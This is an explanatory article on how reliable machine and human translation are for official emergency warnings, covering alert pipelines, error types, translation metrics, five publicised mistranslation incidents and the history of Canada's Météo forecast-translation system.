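# Reliability of machine translation for official emergency warnings and safety instructions

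## How official warnings are issued and translated

An official emergency warning is a short text in which a weather service, civil protection agency or local authority tells people that a hazard is coming, where and when it will strike, and what to do. Agencies usually write it in the country's official or majority language, which some of the people in danger cannot read well. An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies have traditionally relied on bilingual forecasters and hired translators to reach these readers, and now also use machine translation (translation by software).

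The reliability of a translated warning depends partly on the software. It also depends on the stage between forecaster and reader at which the warning is translated, and on whether someone who knows both languages reads the translation before the public does.

### From the forecaster to the reader

An invented warning will help to follow the route. At nine in the evening a river is rising above a small American town, and the forecaster on duty writes:

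> Flash flood in Lower Ashby. Water will reach Mill Road by 9:15 pm. Climb to higher ground now, on foot. Do not cross the bridge.

Agencies can warn the public with a Wireless Emergency Alert, a message of at most 360 characters sent to mobile phones in a chosen area. The *Third Report and Order* (2023), a ruling by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the steps. The agency enters its text in approved software, which saves it in the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard file format for alerts. The file goes to a Federal Emergency Management Agency system, which authenticates the sender, validates the file and passes it to the phone companies. Most of these companies broadcast the alert from their masts to every capable phone in range. The checks cover only the sender and the format, so they would not catch a mistranslation.

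The agency can translate an alert before sending it. An alert file can hold several languages, each in its own block with a headline, description and instructions, as Google's guide for alert publishers, *Support multiple languages*, shows. This is the only stage at which people who know the hazard can compare the translation with the original, but translating is optional. A phone displays a Spanish alert only if the agency supplied one and the owner has chosen Spanish in the settings, according to AT&T's *Find out about Wireless Emergency Alerts*. The US National Weather Service supplies Spanish with all its phone alerts. State and local authorities, whose alerts may contain evacuation orders, sent most of theirs in English only between December 2019 and December 2024, GAO found. The weather service also has an AI translation programme in five languages, but these translations do not go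 into phone or broadcast alerts, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026).

Radio and television stations receive warnings through a separate network, the Emergency Alert System, and can choose whether to air them. An agency can request a broadcast in another language, but the station makes that choice when it programs its equipment, according to an FCC proposal in the Federal Register. Very few of these messages go out in languages other than English, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Part 11 of the Commission’s Rules* (2024). A station can also translate alerts itself. TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Introduces Multilingual EAS Translation Software* describes a module that automatically translates English alerts into Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Italian, Polish or Lithuanian. Because this happens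 after the text has left the agency, any check falls to the station, which may have nobody on shift who reads the language.

The last place a warning can be translated is the reader's own phone. Google (2026) announced in release notes of 11 May that Android phones can translate Wireless Emergency Alerts into the language of the device, although 9to5Google's *may 2026 google system updates* (2026) cautions that a function on this list may take months to reach everyone. Each phone produces its own wording after the alert has arrived, so nobody checks the translation and the agency never sees it. In 2023 the FCC considered requiring software translation of phone alerts but declined for the time being. The National Weather Service had told the FCC of cases in which a poor or incomplete translation could make readers misinterpret a call to action. The US Geological Survey, which issues earthquake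 alerts, worried that software might translate place names, turning Shoemaker Road into "Camino del Zapatero", a road that does not exist.

### How the software works

The oldest method uses hand-written rules. Linguists give the program a dictionary and a grammar for each language, which it uses to analyse a sentence, look up the words and rebuild the sentence in the other language. Canada's Météo system translated weather forecasts between English and French this way from 1977 to 2001. It handled about 80% of the material and passed the rest to people, according to Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*. Rules work only where the language is narrow and repetitive, but the program can stop when a sentence does not fit them, which alerts a person to the problem.

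Neural networks give no such signal. Developers train them on large collections of human-translated sentences. The network converts the source sentence into numbers and generates the translation piece by piece, each piece a probable continuation of what came before. The output therefore tends to read well even when the meaning is lost. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, studied Google Translate's English versions of Arabic posts about mental health. Arabic speakers sometimes use a particle that normally means "no" to add emphasis. Whenever a post used it this way, the software produced a fluent English sentence with the opposite meaning.

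General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from text of every kind and translate when a user asks, following any instructions about style or audience. Ayvazyan and colleagues, for instance, had ChatGPT list the features of the best warning texts in Spanish and Chinese and then use that list to revise its translations. Language models also have their own kinds of failure. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic information. They counted blank answers, answers in the wrong language, endless repetitions and statements that the model could not do the task as failures. OpenAI's content filters also blocked some harmless health sentences. Suppliers combine methods, and the weather service's contractor uses a language model with neural translation.

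An agency can also use text translated before an emergency. Templates are whole alerts, sometimes with blanks, that people translate in advance. The templates that the FCC now prescribes for phones (Federal Register, 2025) have blanks for the agency, the place, the time and a web link. A phrase catalogue, like the one used for the Swiss avalanche bulletin, holds sentence patterns and options that the forecaster combines. A translation memory stores approved translations of past sentences and reuses them when the same sentence recurs.

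All of these let people check the translations before an emergency, but the messages are less detailed. A storm-watch text on NYC Emergency Management's *Notify NYC* page, which the city offers in Arabic among other languages, covers "all or part of New York City" and refers the reader elsewhere for the exact place and time. A template for Lower Ashby could already include the flood and the higher ground, but it would mention the bridge only if somebody had thought to include it beforehand.

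### How much a person checks

For new text, the agency must decide how much human work to add to the machine translation. If it adds none, the public gets raw output, which no person has checked. The weather service publishes some translations this way, with a notice that they may contain errors and that the English text is the authorised version.

In post-editing, a person corrects the machine's draft before publication. How many errors this catches depends on the editor and on whether the editor works from the original. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Binary to Bilingual*, their account of the weather service's programme, that omissions are hard to spot because the remaining text can read fluently and show no sign of a gap. Editors can also miss errors when they have the original. Ayvazyan and colleagues asked Spanish-speaking students to correct ChatGPT's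 translation of earthquake instructions. The English told people not to shelter in a doorway unless it was strong and close by, but the Spanish used the ordinary word for a door. Only 13% of the students changed it. They were undergraduates, and professional translators might well do better, but the result is a reason not to treat human review as a guarantee.

Full human translation starts from the original text, ideally with a second person reading the result, and takes longest. Human translators make mistakes too, so software should be compared with what people produce under time pressure. A named translator or editor can also answer for the text, a benefit largely separate from error rates. Ayvazyan and colleagues consider human revision necessary partly for that reason.

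### Kinds of error

Minor translation errors in a warning, such as a wrong gender or clumsy word order, reduce the agency's credibility somewhat and slow the reader by a second or two. The table shows four invented examples of more serious errors in the Lower Ashby warning, with the faulty translations put back into English.

| Error | Original | What the reader gets | What the reader may do |
|---|---|---|---|
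| Reversed instruction | Do not cross the bridge. | Cross the bridge. | Walk onto the bridge |
| Omission | Climb to higher ground now, on foot. | Climb to higher ground now. | Take the car and meet the water on the road |
| Wrong number | by 9:15 pm | by 9:50 pm | Spend half an hour packing |
| Fluent but vague verb | Climb to higher ground now | Withdraw to safety now | Go down to the cellar |

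A critical error is a translation error that could lead a reader to do something harmful or miss a necessary action. Saadany and colleagues instead define it as output that departs dangerously from the intended message but is fluent enough that a reader who does not know the source language will not notice. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a critique of a multilingual translation benchmark, defines critical errors by the text alone, as those that distort the meaning so badly that the content becomes unfit for use. Gibberish is critical under that definition, but in a warning it may do less damage than a fluent sentence with one word missing, because the reader can see that something is wrong and ask a neighbour.

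The vague verb in the table is harder to classify. "Withdraw to safety" is a defensible translation in many settings, and it becomes dangerous only if the reader chooses the cellar. Researchers therefore separate understandability, whether a reader can make sense of the text, from actionability, whether the reader can tell what to do and would do the right thing. A translation can do well on one and badly on the other. In the earthquake instructions that Ayvazyan and colleagues tested, a fluent Spanish phrase for "proceed cautiously" led most readers to think that they should stay parked and be careful, when the English meant that they should drive on. The Chinese translation used a word for "cover" that is usually used for gunfights, but nearly everyone still worked out that they should get under something solid. Earlier work by the same group in Australia showed that trust is also necessary.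 Some communities understood a translation and knew what to do, but did not act because they did not trust it.

### Automatic metrics

Asking readers to judge translations is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score translations without a human judge. Most metrics compare the machine's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. Suppose the target language is English and the reference is "Do not cross the bridge." One system produces "Do cross the bridge," and another produces "Stay off the bridge."

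BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference. For sequences of *n* words the overlap is:

*overlap = sequences in the output that also occur in the reference ÷ all sequences in the output*

BLEU combines the overlaps, usually for sequences of one to four words, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. "Do cross the bridge" shares all four of its words and two of its three word pairs with the reference, while "Stay off the bridge" shares two of its four words and one of its three pairs. The reversed instruction scores higher because BLEU doesn't account for which word carries the meaning, and it penalises a correct translation that uses different words.

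TER, the translation edit rate, counts the changes needed to make the output identical to the reference. A change is inserting, deleting or replacing a word, or moving a group of words.

*TER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the reference*

A lower TER is better. The reversed instruction needs one edit, adding the missing "not", so its TER is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The correct paraphrase needs three edits, so its TER is 60%. TER estimates how much typing a correction would take but doesn't measure the harm an uncorrected error could cause.

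chrF++ works mainly on characters. It counts the character sequences, single words and word pairs that the two texts share, and it balances how much of the output occurs in the reference against how much of the reference occurs in the output. A word with the right stem and the wrong ending earns partial credit, which suits languages whose words change form a great deal. Small differences on the page remain small in the score, whatever they mean. An arrival time of 9:50 in place of 9:15 changes two characters.

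COMET is a neural network trained to predict the ratings that people give to translations. It compares representations of meaning, usually those of the source, the output and the reference, so it can give a good paraphrase a high score. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that it predicts human judgements better than the older formulas do. However, Bansal and colleagues found that it does not adequately support many low-resource languages, which have little digital text from which systems can learn, and they cite work showing that it performs poorly on biomedical text.

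Saadany and colleagues tested several metrics, though not COMET, on translations that all contained critical errors. The translations averaged 0.91 out of 1 on BERTScore, another neural metric that compares meaning, or 0.51 after a standard rescaling. They averaged 0.30 on BLEU, or 30 on the more common 100-point scale. A Google guide reproduced by Bansal and colleagues labels the band starting at 30 "understandable to good". The comparison is rough because BLEU behaves erratically on short posts, but it shows that dangerous translations can still receive a respectable average score.

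### Speed against checking

BLEU, TER and chrF++ also cannot score a new warning as it goes out, because they need a human reference translation and none exists yet. Some versions of COMET work without a reference in languages the model covers well. Otherwise, a person has to read the translation to check it, which takes time.

Translation time is known for one type of text, the public hurricane advisory. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that forecasters in Puerto Rico needed 45 minutes to an hour to translate an advisory by hand, and five to seven minutes in 2023, when they corrected a draft produced by software. MeriTalk reported that automatic translation cut the time for weather warnings to about a minute. An hour's delay is acceptable when a hurricane is two days away, but in Lower Ashby the water arrives fifteen minutes after the forecaster starts writing. Earthquake alerts leave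 no time for an editor. The US Geological Survey told the FCC that a delay of even one second can make them less effective.

Local authorities feel the conflict most because many lack the staff or money to translate anything, and the need for haste makes that worse, as GAO observed in a passage quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Ayvazyan and colleagues propose using the time that software saves on drafting to revise and authorise the translation, with the amount of checking decided case by case according to the risk and the time available. Templates cover the emergencies that an agency can foresee. For other urgent warnings, the National Weather Service has built a route that sends the text straight to the translation model without going through an editor, so the warnings that leave the least time to correct a mistake can reach readers unchecked.

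## Translation errors that reached the public

News reports and research papers give both the intended and the published wording of five faulty official messages from 2021 to 2024. An agency published unedited machine translation in only one case. The other errors came from a social media site's translator, an English default that nobody updated, an autocorrect function and a translation company.

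| Case | Intended message | What people read | Literal meaning | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia vaccine page, 2021 | The vaccine is not required | *La vacuna no es necesaria* | The vaccine is not necessary | Raw machine output |
| Hurricane Beryl, 2024 | *Marejada ciclónica* (storm surge) | Cyclonic dizziness | (in English) | Third-party tool |
| Taiwan phone alert, 2024 | In Chinese: a satellite launch has passed over southern Taiwan | Missile flyover Taiwan airspace | (in English) | Outdated template |
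| UK test alert, 2023 | *Eraill yn ddiogel* (others safe) | *Eraill yn Vogel* | Others in Vogel | Autocorrect |
| Alaska storm aid, 2022 | How to apply for disaster aid | Unrelated phrases in Alaska Native languages | "Your husband is a polar bear, skinny" | Human translators |

### Google Translate on a health department's website

The Virginia Department of Health relied on Google Translate to offer its website in more than 90 languages. Its page of common questions about the Covid-19 vaccine said in English that the vaccine was "not required", meaning that it was not compulsory. The Spanish translation was closer to "not needed". WRIC, a television station in Richmond, reported that Spanish readers could conclude they didn't need the vaccine.

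A member of a state advisory group on vaccination raised the problem, and the Virginian-Pilot newspaper reported it. By then the sentence had been online for nearly a month, according to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*, an article about a candidate for governor who took up the issue. The department stood by the translation, telling WRIC that many Spanish speakers read it as intended. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence of health advice because it doesn't address how other readers understood the sentence.

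The new Spanish version used *obligatoria* ("compulsory"), said that the law set no penalty for refusing, and recommended having the vaccine once it was available. The English phrase "the vaccine is not required" also lacks a recommendation, so the revision improved the message as well as the translation. However, the department kept using Google Translate. A month later, a newspaper reporter whose first language is Spanish found it on the state's new vaccine registration site, according to Graham's *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*.

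This error was critical because it could hide an action that readers needed to take. It is not known whether it did. WRIC noted that Latino Virginians were catching Covid-19 at alarming rates but did not identify anyone who had skipped the vaccine because of the sentence. Such people would be hard to find, because someone misled by a fluent sentence has no reason to complain about it.

Other unedited machine translations have contained milder mistakes. When Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan in October 2019, Tokyo's metropolitan government published machine-translated updates throughout the day in languages including English, Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the updates frequently misspelled names. A misspelled district name in a warning could leave residents unsure whether they are in danger.

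### Facebook and Hurricane Beryl

During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the US National Hurricane Center warned in a Spanish Facebook post of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane drives ashore. The center was then testing the weather service's AI translation system. The post used the correct term, *marejada ciclónica*, but Facebook's automatic English translation got it wrong several times, at worst as "cyclonic dizziness", according to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues.

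They speculate that nobody had trained Facebook's translator on weather terms in several languages. The spelling may have played a part, since *mareada*, Spanish for "dizzy", differs from *marejada* by one letter.

English-speaking users commented on the error, some alarmed and some amused. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report confusion but no injury, and they mention no correction. The error was less dangerous because it reached English speakers, and the hurricane center also publishes its warnings in English. A similar mistake in a translation from English could reach people who have no other version they can read. A warning about cyclonic dizziness was also too absurd for people to act on. A more plausible mistranslation, such as "rough seas", would have raised fewer questions and might have persuaded someone that only boats were at risk.

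The mistake happened after publication, so even the best translators at the hurricane center could not have prevented it. Android's translation of phone alerts carries the same risk.

### Taiwan's missile alert

On the afternoon of 9 January 2024, four days before a presidential election, phones across Taiwan received an alert in Chinese and English. The Chinese text said that China had launched a rocket carrying a satellite at 3:04 pm and that it had already passed over southern Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2024). It asked people to take care and report any debris. Howarth's *Taiwan braces for Chinese 'missile' strike following Defense Ministry comms blunder* gives the English text as "[Air raid Alert] Missile flyover Taiwan airspace,be aware."

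Taiwan's Defense Ministry sent an alert about a Chinese satellite launch, and the English text wrongly described the rocket as a missile. Associated Press' *Taiwan’s Defense Ministry mistranslates an alert, erroneously saying China launched a missile* (2024) treated this as a translation error, but the ministry's own account suggests that nobody had translated the new message. The system held a default English text, which the ministry said "was not revised", according to The War Zone's *Chinese Rocket Launch Rattles Taiwan*. The default did not fit the event because this was Taiwan's first nationwide alert for a Chinese satellite launch. The English text also omitted the launch time, the fact that the rocket had already gone past, and the request to report debris. Someone who read only English was warned of an attack that was not happening and received no usable instruction.

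Foreign Minister Joseph Wu was holding a press conference for dozens of foreign reporters when the mistranslated alert sounded on phones in the room. President Tsai Ing-wen told a campaign event that the object was a satellite and that people should not worry. The defence ministry later apologised, and the main opposition party accused the ministry of misleading the public.

Accounts of the harm conflict. Howarth wrote of widespread panic, particularly among people who did not speak Chinese. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Missile Alert* described a surprisingly brief moment of shock, with no rush for the exits. Both accounts may be right about different people, since most residents could read the Chinese.

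Templates remain attractive despite this. Hamamatsu City (2023), in Japan, announced a system that assembles emergency emails in English, Portuguese and simplified Japanese from stored templates chosen by disaster type. The city expected the messages to be accurate and to go out much sooner than manual translations. Someone still has to notice when no template fits the event and stop the system from sending the closest one.

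### An autocorrected word in Welsh

The UK government held the first nationwide test of its phone alerts on Sunday 23 April 2023. In Wales, the message was in English and Welsh. The Welsh version had *eraill yn Vogel* instead of *eraill yn ddiogel* ("others safe"). Vogel, the name of a ski resort in Slovenia, is not a Welsh word, and Welsh has no letter v.

People in Wales spotted a wrong Welsh word in a UK government emergency phone alert, according to ITV News' *People spot Welsh language error on UK Government emergency phone alert* (2023). BBC News' *Welsh language error in government emergency alert* (2023) reported that the government first blamed a "technical error" and said it would put this right in future. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden then told Parliament that an online system had autocorrected the word, according to BBC News' *Emergency alert test* (2023). If so, the Welsh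 may have been correct when the translator finished it, and a check before someone pasted it into the alert software would have missed the mistake. The last check therefore has to cover the text that the phones will display.

Dowden insisted that the essential meaning of the message was unchanged. That is fair in this case, because the message was a test and the English text appeared beside the Welsh. The same function could do more damage if it changed the name of a village in an evacuation order. Dowden also said that one in five compatible phones did not receive the alert, partly because of a problem on the Three network. In a flood, that failure would have mattered far more than the ski resort error, although it attracted fewer jokes.

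### The polar bear documents

In September 2022 the remains of Typhoon Merbok flooded Alaska's west coast, damaging homes and destroying fishing and hunting equipment. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions for claiming aid into the Alaska Native languages Central Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people in the worst-hit region, at least half its population, learn Yup'ik before English, and another 3,000 further north speak Iñupiaq, according to KTOO's *FEMA sent ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief information to Alaska Native people* (2023).

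Documents meant to give Alaska Natives instructions for FEMA aid had nothing to do with disaster aid. The Christian Science Monitor's *Skinny polar bears FEMA aid instructions confound Alaska Natives* reported that one passage said someone would go hunting very early the next day and bring nothing, and another described the reader's husband as a skinny polar bear. One document was entirely in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada. National Native News reported that at least six were patchworks of phrases copied from elsewhere. Gary Holton, a linguist who spent 20 years documenting Alaska's languages, told the outlet that a reader might recognise a couple of dates without knowing what they were for. The only useful part would have been a web address.

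Julia Jimmie, a translator at the local radio station KYUK, recognised that the Yup'ik text was gibberish, and other speakers could not understand it either. It had nevertheless passed through a translation company and a federal agency. KYUK reported this in January 2023, almost four months after the storm.

FEMA dismissed the company, Accent on Languages. Its chief executive, Caroline Lee, apologised and promised an internal review and a refund of $5,116, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023), although National Native News reported that FEMA had paid nearly $30,000. The company later overhauled how it vets and evaluates translators and made them sign a code of ethics. FEMA said in January that it no longer worked with the company, but by October Alaska Public Media (2023) had found nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with it since September 2022. It was unclear how much of that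 FEMA had paid.

The documents did not contain the instructions people needed to claim money for repairs, though the reports do not establish how many claims this delayed or prevented. The errors also caused distress. Tara Sweeney, whose great-grandfather helped develop the Iñupiaq alphabet, told the Associated Press that they reminded her of the trauma of the years when government and schools stopped Alaska Native children from speaking their languages.

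Alaska Public Media describes the translations as fraudulent, and copied phrases are hard to explain as honest mistakes. The case is therefore better evidence about how agencies buy translations than about how often competent translators make mistakes. FEMA paid for human translation and, judging by the outcome, had nobody who could read the result. A Yup'ik speaker checking the documents for ten minutes would have stopped their release. A bilingual reader checking the final text would also have caught the word "missile" in Taiwan's alert and the ski resort named in the Welsh one. Virginia's sentence might have passed such a check, since the department defended it even after the complaint.

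### Human translation, silence and false alarms

Minor errors by human translators rarely make the news, but reviews of their work find them. The National Weather Service trained its translation software on past Spanish translations from its Puerto Rico office. Linguists cleaning that archive removed more than 9,000 problems, such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms, from about 44,000 sentences, according to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues. Many came from minor human errors or changes in the office's preferences. The translators were experienced bilingual forecasters, and few of the problems are likely to have endangered anyone. Still, a test that expects software to match a flawless human translation holds it to a higher standard than these forecasters met.

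For many readers, the realistic alternative to machine translation is no translation. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Nhu Hoang, a 27-year-old Vietnamese woman visiting Sendai, received an emergency email from the local government during Typhoon Hagibis. She panicked because she could not understand the Japanese phrase for "evacuation advisory", and said that English would have been very useful. A clumsy machine translation would probably have helped her, as long as it did not reverse the advice. A wrong one could have left her worse off than the Japanese text, which she at least knew she had not understood.

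Translation can add errors to those an agency has already made in the original warning. On 16 October 2026, Japan's weather agency warned much of the country of strong shaking from a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. It cancelled the warning eight minutes later, after some train services had stopped, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The agency's system had misidentified the epicentre and overestimated the magnitude. The real earthquake was a 6.9 in Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and the strongest shaking in Japan reached only 1 on an intensity scale that goes up to 7. A perfect translation would have spread the false alarm to more people, so a cancellation needs translating as quickly as the original alert.

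### Why a list of incidents cannot give an error rate

It is tempting to count such cases and conclude that machine translation is dangerous, or that it is safer than people because only two of the five involved it. The count supports neither conclusion. The number of incidents that become public depends on three quantities:

*reported incidents = messages sent × error rate × share of errors that someone notices and reports*

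An agency cannot work out its translation error rate from newspaper reports, even if it knows how many messages it sent, because it does not know how many errors went unreported. Suppose one agency sends 10,000 translated warnings, 1% of them contain a critical error, and the public notices and reports 2% of those errors. Two incidents reach the newspapers. If another agency sends 400 warnings with an error rate of 5%, and the public reports 10% of the errors, two incidents also reach the newspapers, although the second agency's translations are five times as likely to be wrong.

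People are also more likely to report some kinds of error than others. Errors involving ski resorts, missiles and polar bears attract attention because they are absurd or alarming. Virginia's sentence was grammatical and plausible, and it stayed on a public website for nearly a month even though Spanish is the most widely spoken language in the United States after English. A fluent error in a less common language could last much longer. Incident lists therefore probably overrepresent comical errors relative to the fluent ones that readers would act on.

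Whether an error becomes public also depends on who reads the translation. A test alert sent to phones across Wales reached many Welsh readers within seconds. The Alaska documents came to light partly because a local station employed a Yup'ik translator. In a small language community with no newsroom, people might just throw the same documents away. A lack of reported errors in a language may therefore mean that the translations are good, or that nobody who reads them has access to a reporter.

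Compiling these errors introduces further selection bias. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), published on a blog for professional interpreters, collects real cases, including a man arrested after software turned his greeting into a threat and an international broadcaster that dropped its AI translation service after a politically explosive mistake. The cases may all be accurate, but they were chosen for being scary, as the title indicates, and interpreters have little reason to collect examples of the software working.

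A deliberate check avoids some of these problems. In April 2021 the National Health Law Program, an American advocacy group, filed a civil rights complaint about language barriers during the pandemic. Its investigation found translations by the City and County of Los Angeles to be "up to 50% inaccurate", according to Public Health Post's *Vaccinations Lost in Translation*. This is closer to an error rate than anything the five incidents provide, because the investigation looked for errors rather than finding them by chance. But "up to" describes the worst result, not the average, and the figure means little unless readers know whether it counts words, sentences or documents, and how serious the errors were, since a reversed instruction and a missing accent could both make a sentence inaccurate.

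Even an accurate error rate would soon be out of date. Ayvazyan and colleagues had identified machine translation errors that could have led to deaths, and generative AI systems repeated two of the major ones. Three months later, the same systems no longer made those errors. Virginia's sentence came from Google Translate in 2021. Today's version may translate it correctly, but it may also make new mistakes. An agency choosing software now would therefore learn more from testing its own warnings on the current system than from any list of past failures.

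## Canada's Météo system and what replaced it

Canada's weather service has relied on machine translation for most of the past fifty years, and the software's developers and users recorded how often it failed and who dealt with the failures. Federal institutions must publish in English and French at the same time and to the same standard. This is difficult for weather forecasts because forecasters issue a new one about every six hours, and the old one is then useless.

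The texts were also tedious to translate. Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, reports that few translators stayed in the weather section for more than six months. One translator suggested that forecasts might be suited to machine translation because they were repetitive and narrow in scope.

### From prototype to daily use

In May 1975 the government's Translation Bureau commissioned the software from TAUM, a machine translation research group at the University of Montreal. The group delivered a first version a year later. Preparing it for daily use took another year, and the government hired Thouin's company to finish the work. Météo started on 25 May 1977 with forecasts from Halifax and Toronto, and covered the whole country from June 1978.

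Some accounts say that Météo started in 1981 or 1982, but that is too late, since *MÉTÉO* (Chandioux and Guéraud, 1981) described it in March 1981 as a system that had already stood the test of time. The later dates probably refer to its formal adoption and to Météo 2, which John Chandioux rewrote for microcomputers in the early 1980s. *METEO, an operational system for the translation of public weather forecasts* (Chandioux, 1976) used the word "operational" in March 1976, before the first version was due and more than a year before daily use began.

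### How Météo translated a sentence

Forecasts were written like telegrams, often without articles or verbs, so the software could not rely on normal English grammar. Its rules were based mainly on meaning. Most sentences described a weather condition or a change from one condition to another.

Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005), in *From the Real World to Real Words*, reproduce a Montreal forecast of 31 December 2001 that contains the sentence "Variable cloudiness with flurries." The published French is *Ciel variable avec averses de neige*. Météo may have been retired by then, but the sentence is typical of its material. Following the stages that Thouin lists, the software would have handled it roughly like this:

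1. It identifies the message as a forecast from its code, separates the heading from the sentences, and rejects any sentence damaged in transmission.
2. It expands abbreviations and looks for fixed expressions. "Variable cloudiness" could be one, with the French equivalent *ciel variable* (literally "variable sky").
3. It looks up the other words. The dictionary lists "flurries" as a plural noun and gives the translation *averses de neige* ("snow showers").
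4. It converts dates, times and temperatures. This sentence has none, but "4.30 PM EST" in the heading becomes *16H30 HNE*.
5. It groups the words into a weather condition, here a state of the sky accompanied by snow. If it can analyse only part of the sentence, it rejects the whole sentence.
6. It builds the French from that structure, makes adjectives agree with their nouns, and applies rules of style.

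If a forecaster types "fluries", which is not in the dictionary, Météo rejects the sentence and sends it to a translator, without offering a partial translation or a choice of possible ones. It also rejects sentences with an ambiguous construction or one that its grammar does not cover. Thouin found that many rejections happened because forecasters had ignored the weather service's own rules for writing bulletins.

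### What the 80% figure means

In the early 1980s, the weather section had about 18,000 words to translate each day. It submitted about 11,000 of them to Météo, which translated roughly 80% of those without human help, or about half of the section's total work. People translated the rest, including ice warnings and general weather summaries, which the developers had never intended Météo to handle. This still let the bureau extend its French service across Canada without hiring more staff.

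The 80% figure measures how much Météo translated, not how much of that was correct. Nobody routinely reread the sentences it accepted, because translators only had to fill in the ones it rejected. Thouin considered this unwise and wanted translators to be able to correct the accepted sentences too.

A later study, published in 1985, did measure corrections. According to Langlais and colleagues, Elliott Macklovitch of the Translation Bureau examined 1,257 sentences that Météo 2 translated over 24 hours, setting aside errors caused by typing mistakes or omissions in the English. Of these sentences, 11% differed from the final revised version, which suggests that translators were by then rereading the output. The figure includes changes of style, so the rate of critical errors was probably much lower. However, one day's forecasts cover only one season's weather and may not include the rare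 events for which a mistake matters most.

### Why refusing a sentence is safer

When Météo rejected a sentence, it went to a translator before the public saw it. Software that translates every sentence it is given lacks this step, so readers are left to find its mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, 200 of every 1,000 sentences are unusual. A system that translates every sentence gets 1% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the unusual ones wrong, for a total of 8 + 40 = 48 errors. A second system is equally accurate on ordinary sentences but sends all the unusual ones to a human translator, who gets 1% wrong, for a total of 8 + 2 = 10 errors. The benefit depends on sending the right sentences to the translator. If the system sent 200 at random, about 40 errors would remain.

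Refusal also causes delay, because the sentence has to wait for a translator, and someone must be on duty to receive it. It also doesn't catch mistakes in sentences the software can analyse. If a forecaster typed "high 12" instead of "high minus 12", Météo would have translated the wrong temperature.

### Why warnings were harder

In 2005 people were still translating Canada's weather alerts by hand because the software used for forecasts could not handle them, according to Langlais and colleagues. Their experiments help explain why by showing how repetitive routine forecasts were. They trained a replacement for Météo on about 4.2 million pairs of English and French sentences from 2002 and 2003. The forecasts used only about 10,000 different words. In a separate batch of forecasts, 83% of the English sentences had already appeared word for word in the training material, so a translation memory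 could translate most sentences by reusing stored translations.

New sentences were much harder to translate. The output of the group's statistical translator, a forerunner of today's neural systems, differed from the published translation for 25% of all test sentences and 64% of those missing from the training material. Differing translations were not necessarily wrong, and people judged 77% of a sample of them acceptable. The gap still matters for warnings, because the researchers expected them to be less repetitive than forecasts.

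A translation memory can also produce errors when it retrieves the closest sentence instead of an exact match. For "High 12 early this morning", the ten best candidates included three sentences about fog or mist and the French for "high of minus 12 this morning", where one word makes the temperature wrong by 24 degrees.

The same laboratory later built a system specifically for warnings. In *Designing a machine translation system for Canadian weather warnings*, Gotti, Langlais and Lapalme (2013) reported that the task looked simple in principle, but preparing the training texts and formatting the finished warnings were difficult. They carried out four human evaluations as well as automatic scoring.

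### Software drafts and human correction

Météo's method spread beyond Canada. Chandioux and Grimaila (1996), in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, describe a system their company made for the US National Weather Service to provide French and English weather information at the Atlanta Olympics. In Canada, Météo remained in use until 2001, when a competing program replaced it after a public tender. Langlais and colleagues wrote in 2005 as if Météo were still running. They had no access to the software and judged it by published forecasts, so they may have been studying its successor's translations.

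By 2024 the Translation Bureau was using software for warnings too, with people correcting every draft. Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024), addressed to possible suppliers, describes the software as trained only on bulletins and alerts that the team had already translated. Specialist translators were available day and night to compare its drafts with the originals.

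In the financial year 2022–23 the weather service issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins, containing 2.15 million translated words, an average of 55 words per text. The bureau had agreed to return 90% of the most urgent jobs within two minutes, while the least urgent could take up to half an hour. Human checking can therefore be quick when texts are short and a trained team is waiting, though Canada needed that team for only one pair of languages.

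Environment Canada also published sample drafts beside the translators' corrections. The table gives the worst passages from several of the drafts, with the French translated back into English.

| English original | Machine's French, in English | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Lee | Hurricane winds | The storm loses its name |
| Toonie size hail | Risk of a two-dollar coin | The hail disappears |
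| Rainy River | Saguenay | The wrong place |
| A flooding risk with these bands | Risks under these bands of snow | Rain becomes snow and the flood disappears |
| A cold front will usher in the first Arctic air | A cold front will bring showers and the first spell of Arctic air | Showers added |

The first error probably came from the training texts. In weather bulletins "lee" usually means the sheltered side of a lake or mountain, which French expresses with the word for wind. Hail the size of a "toonie", Canada's two-dollar coin, can injure people, but a reader would at least notice that the French made no sense.

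The Rainy River error is more dangerous. The town is in western Ontario, and Saguenay is in Quebec, well over a thousand kilometres away. A French speaker in Rainy River could not have told from the list of places that the severe thunderstorm warning applied there. This is a critical error, and a person had to compare the draft with the English to find it. The added showers are less serious but equally hard to spot, since the French sentence reads well.

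Some drafts also contained mistakes that Météo would have stopped. A forecaster had written that the hurricane's wind field would "exand", and the software copied "exand" into the French sentence. Météo would have rejected the sentence because the word was not in its dictionary.

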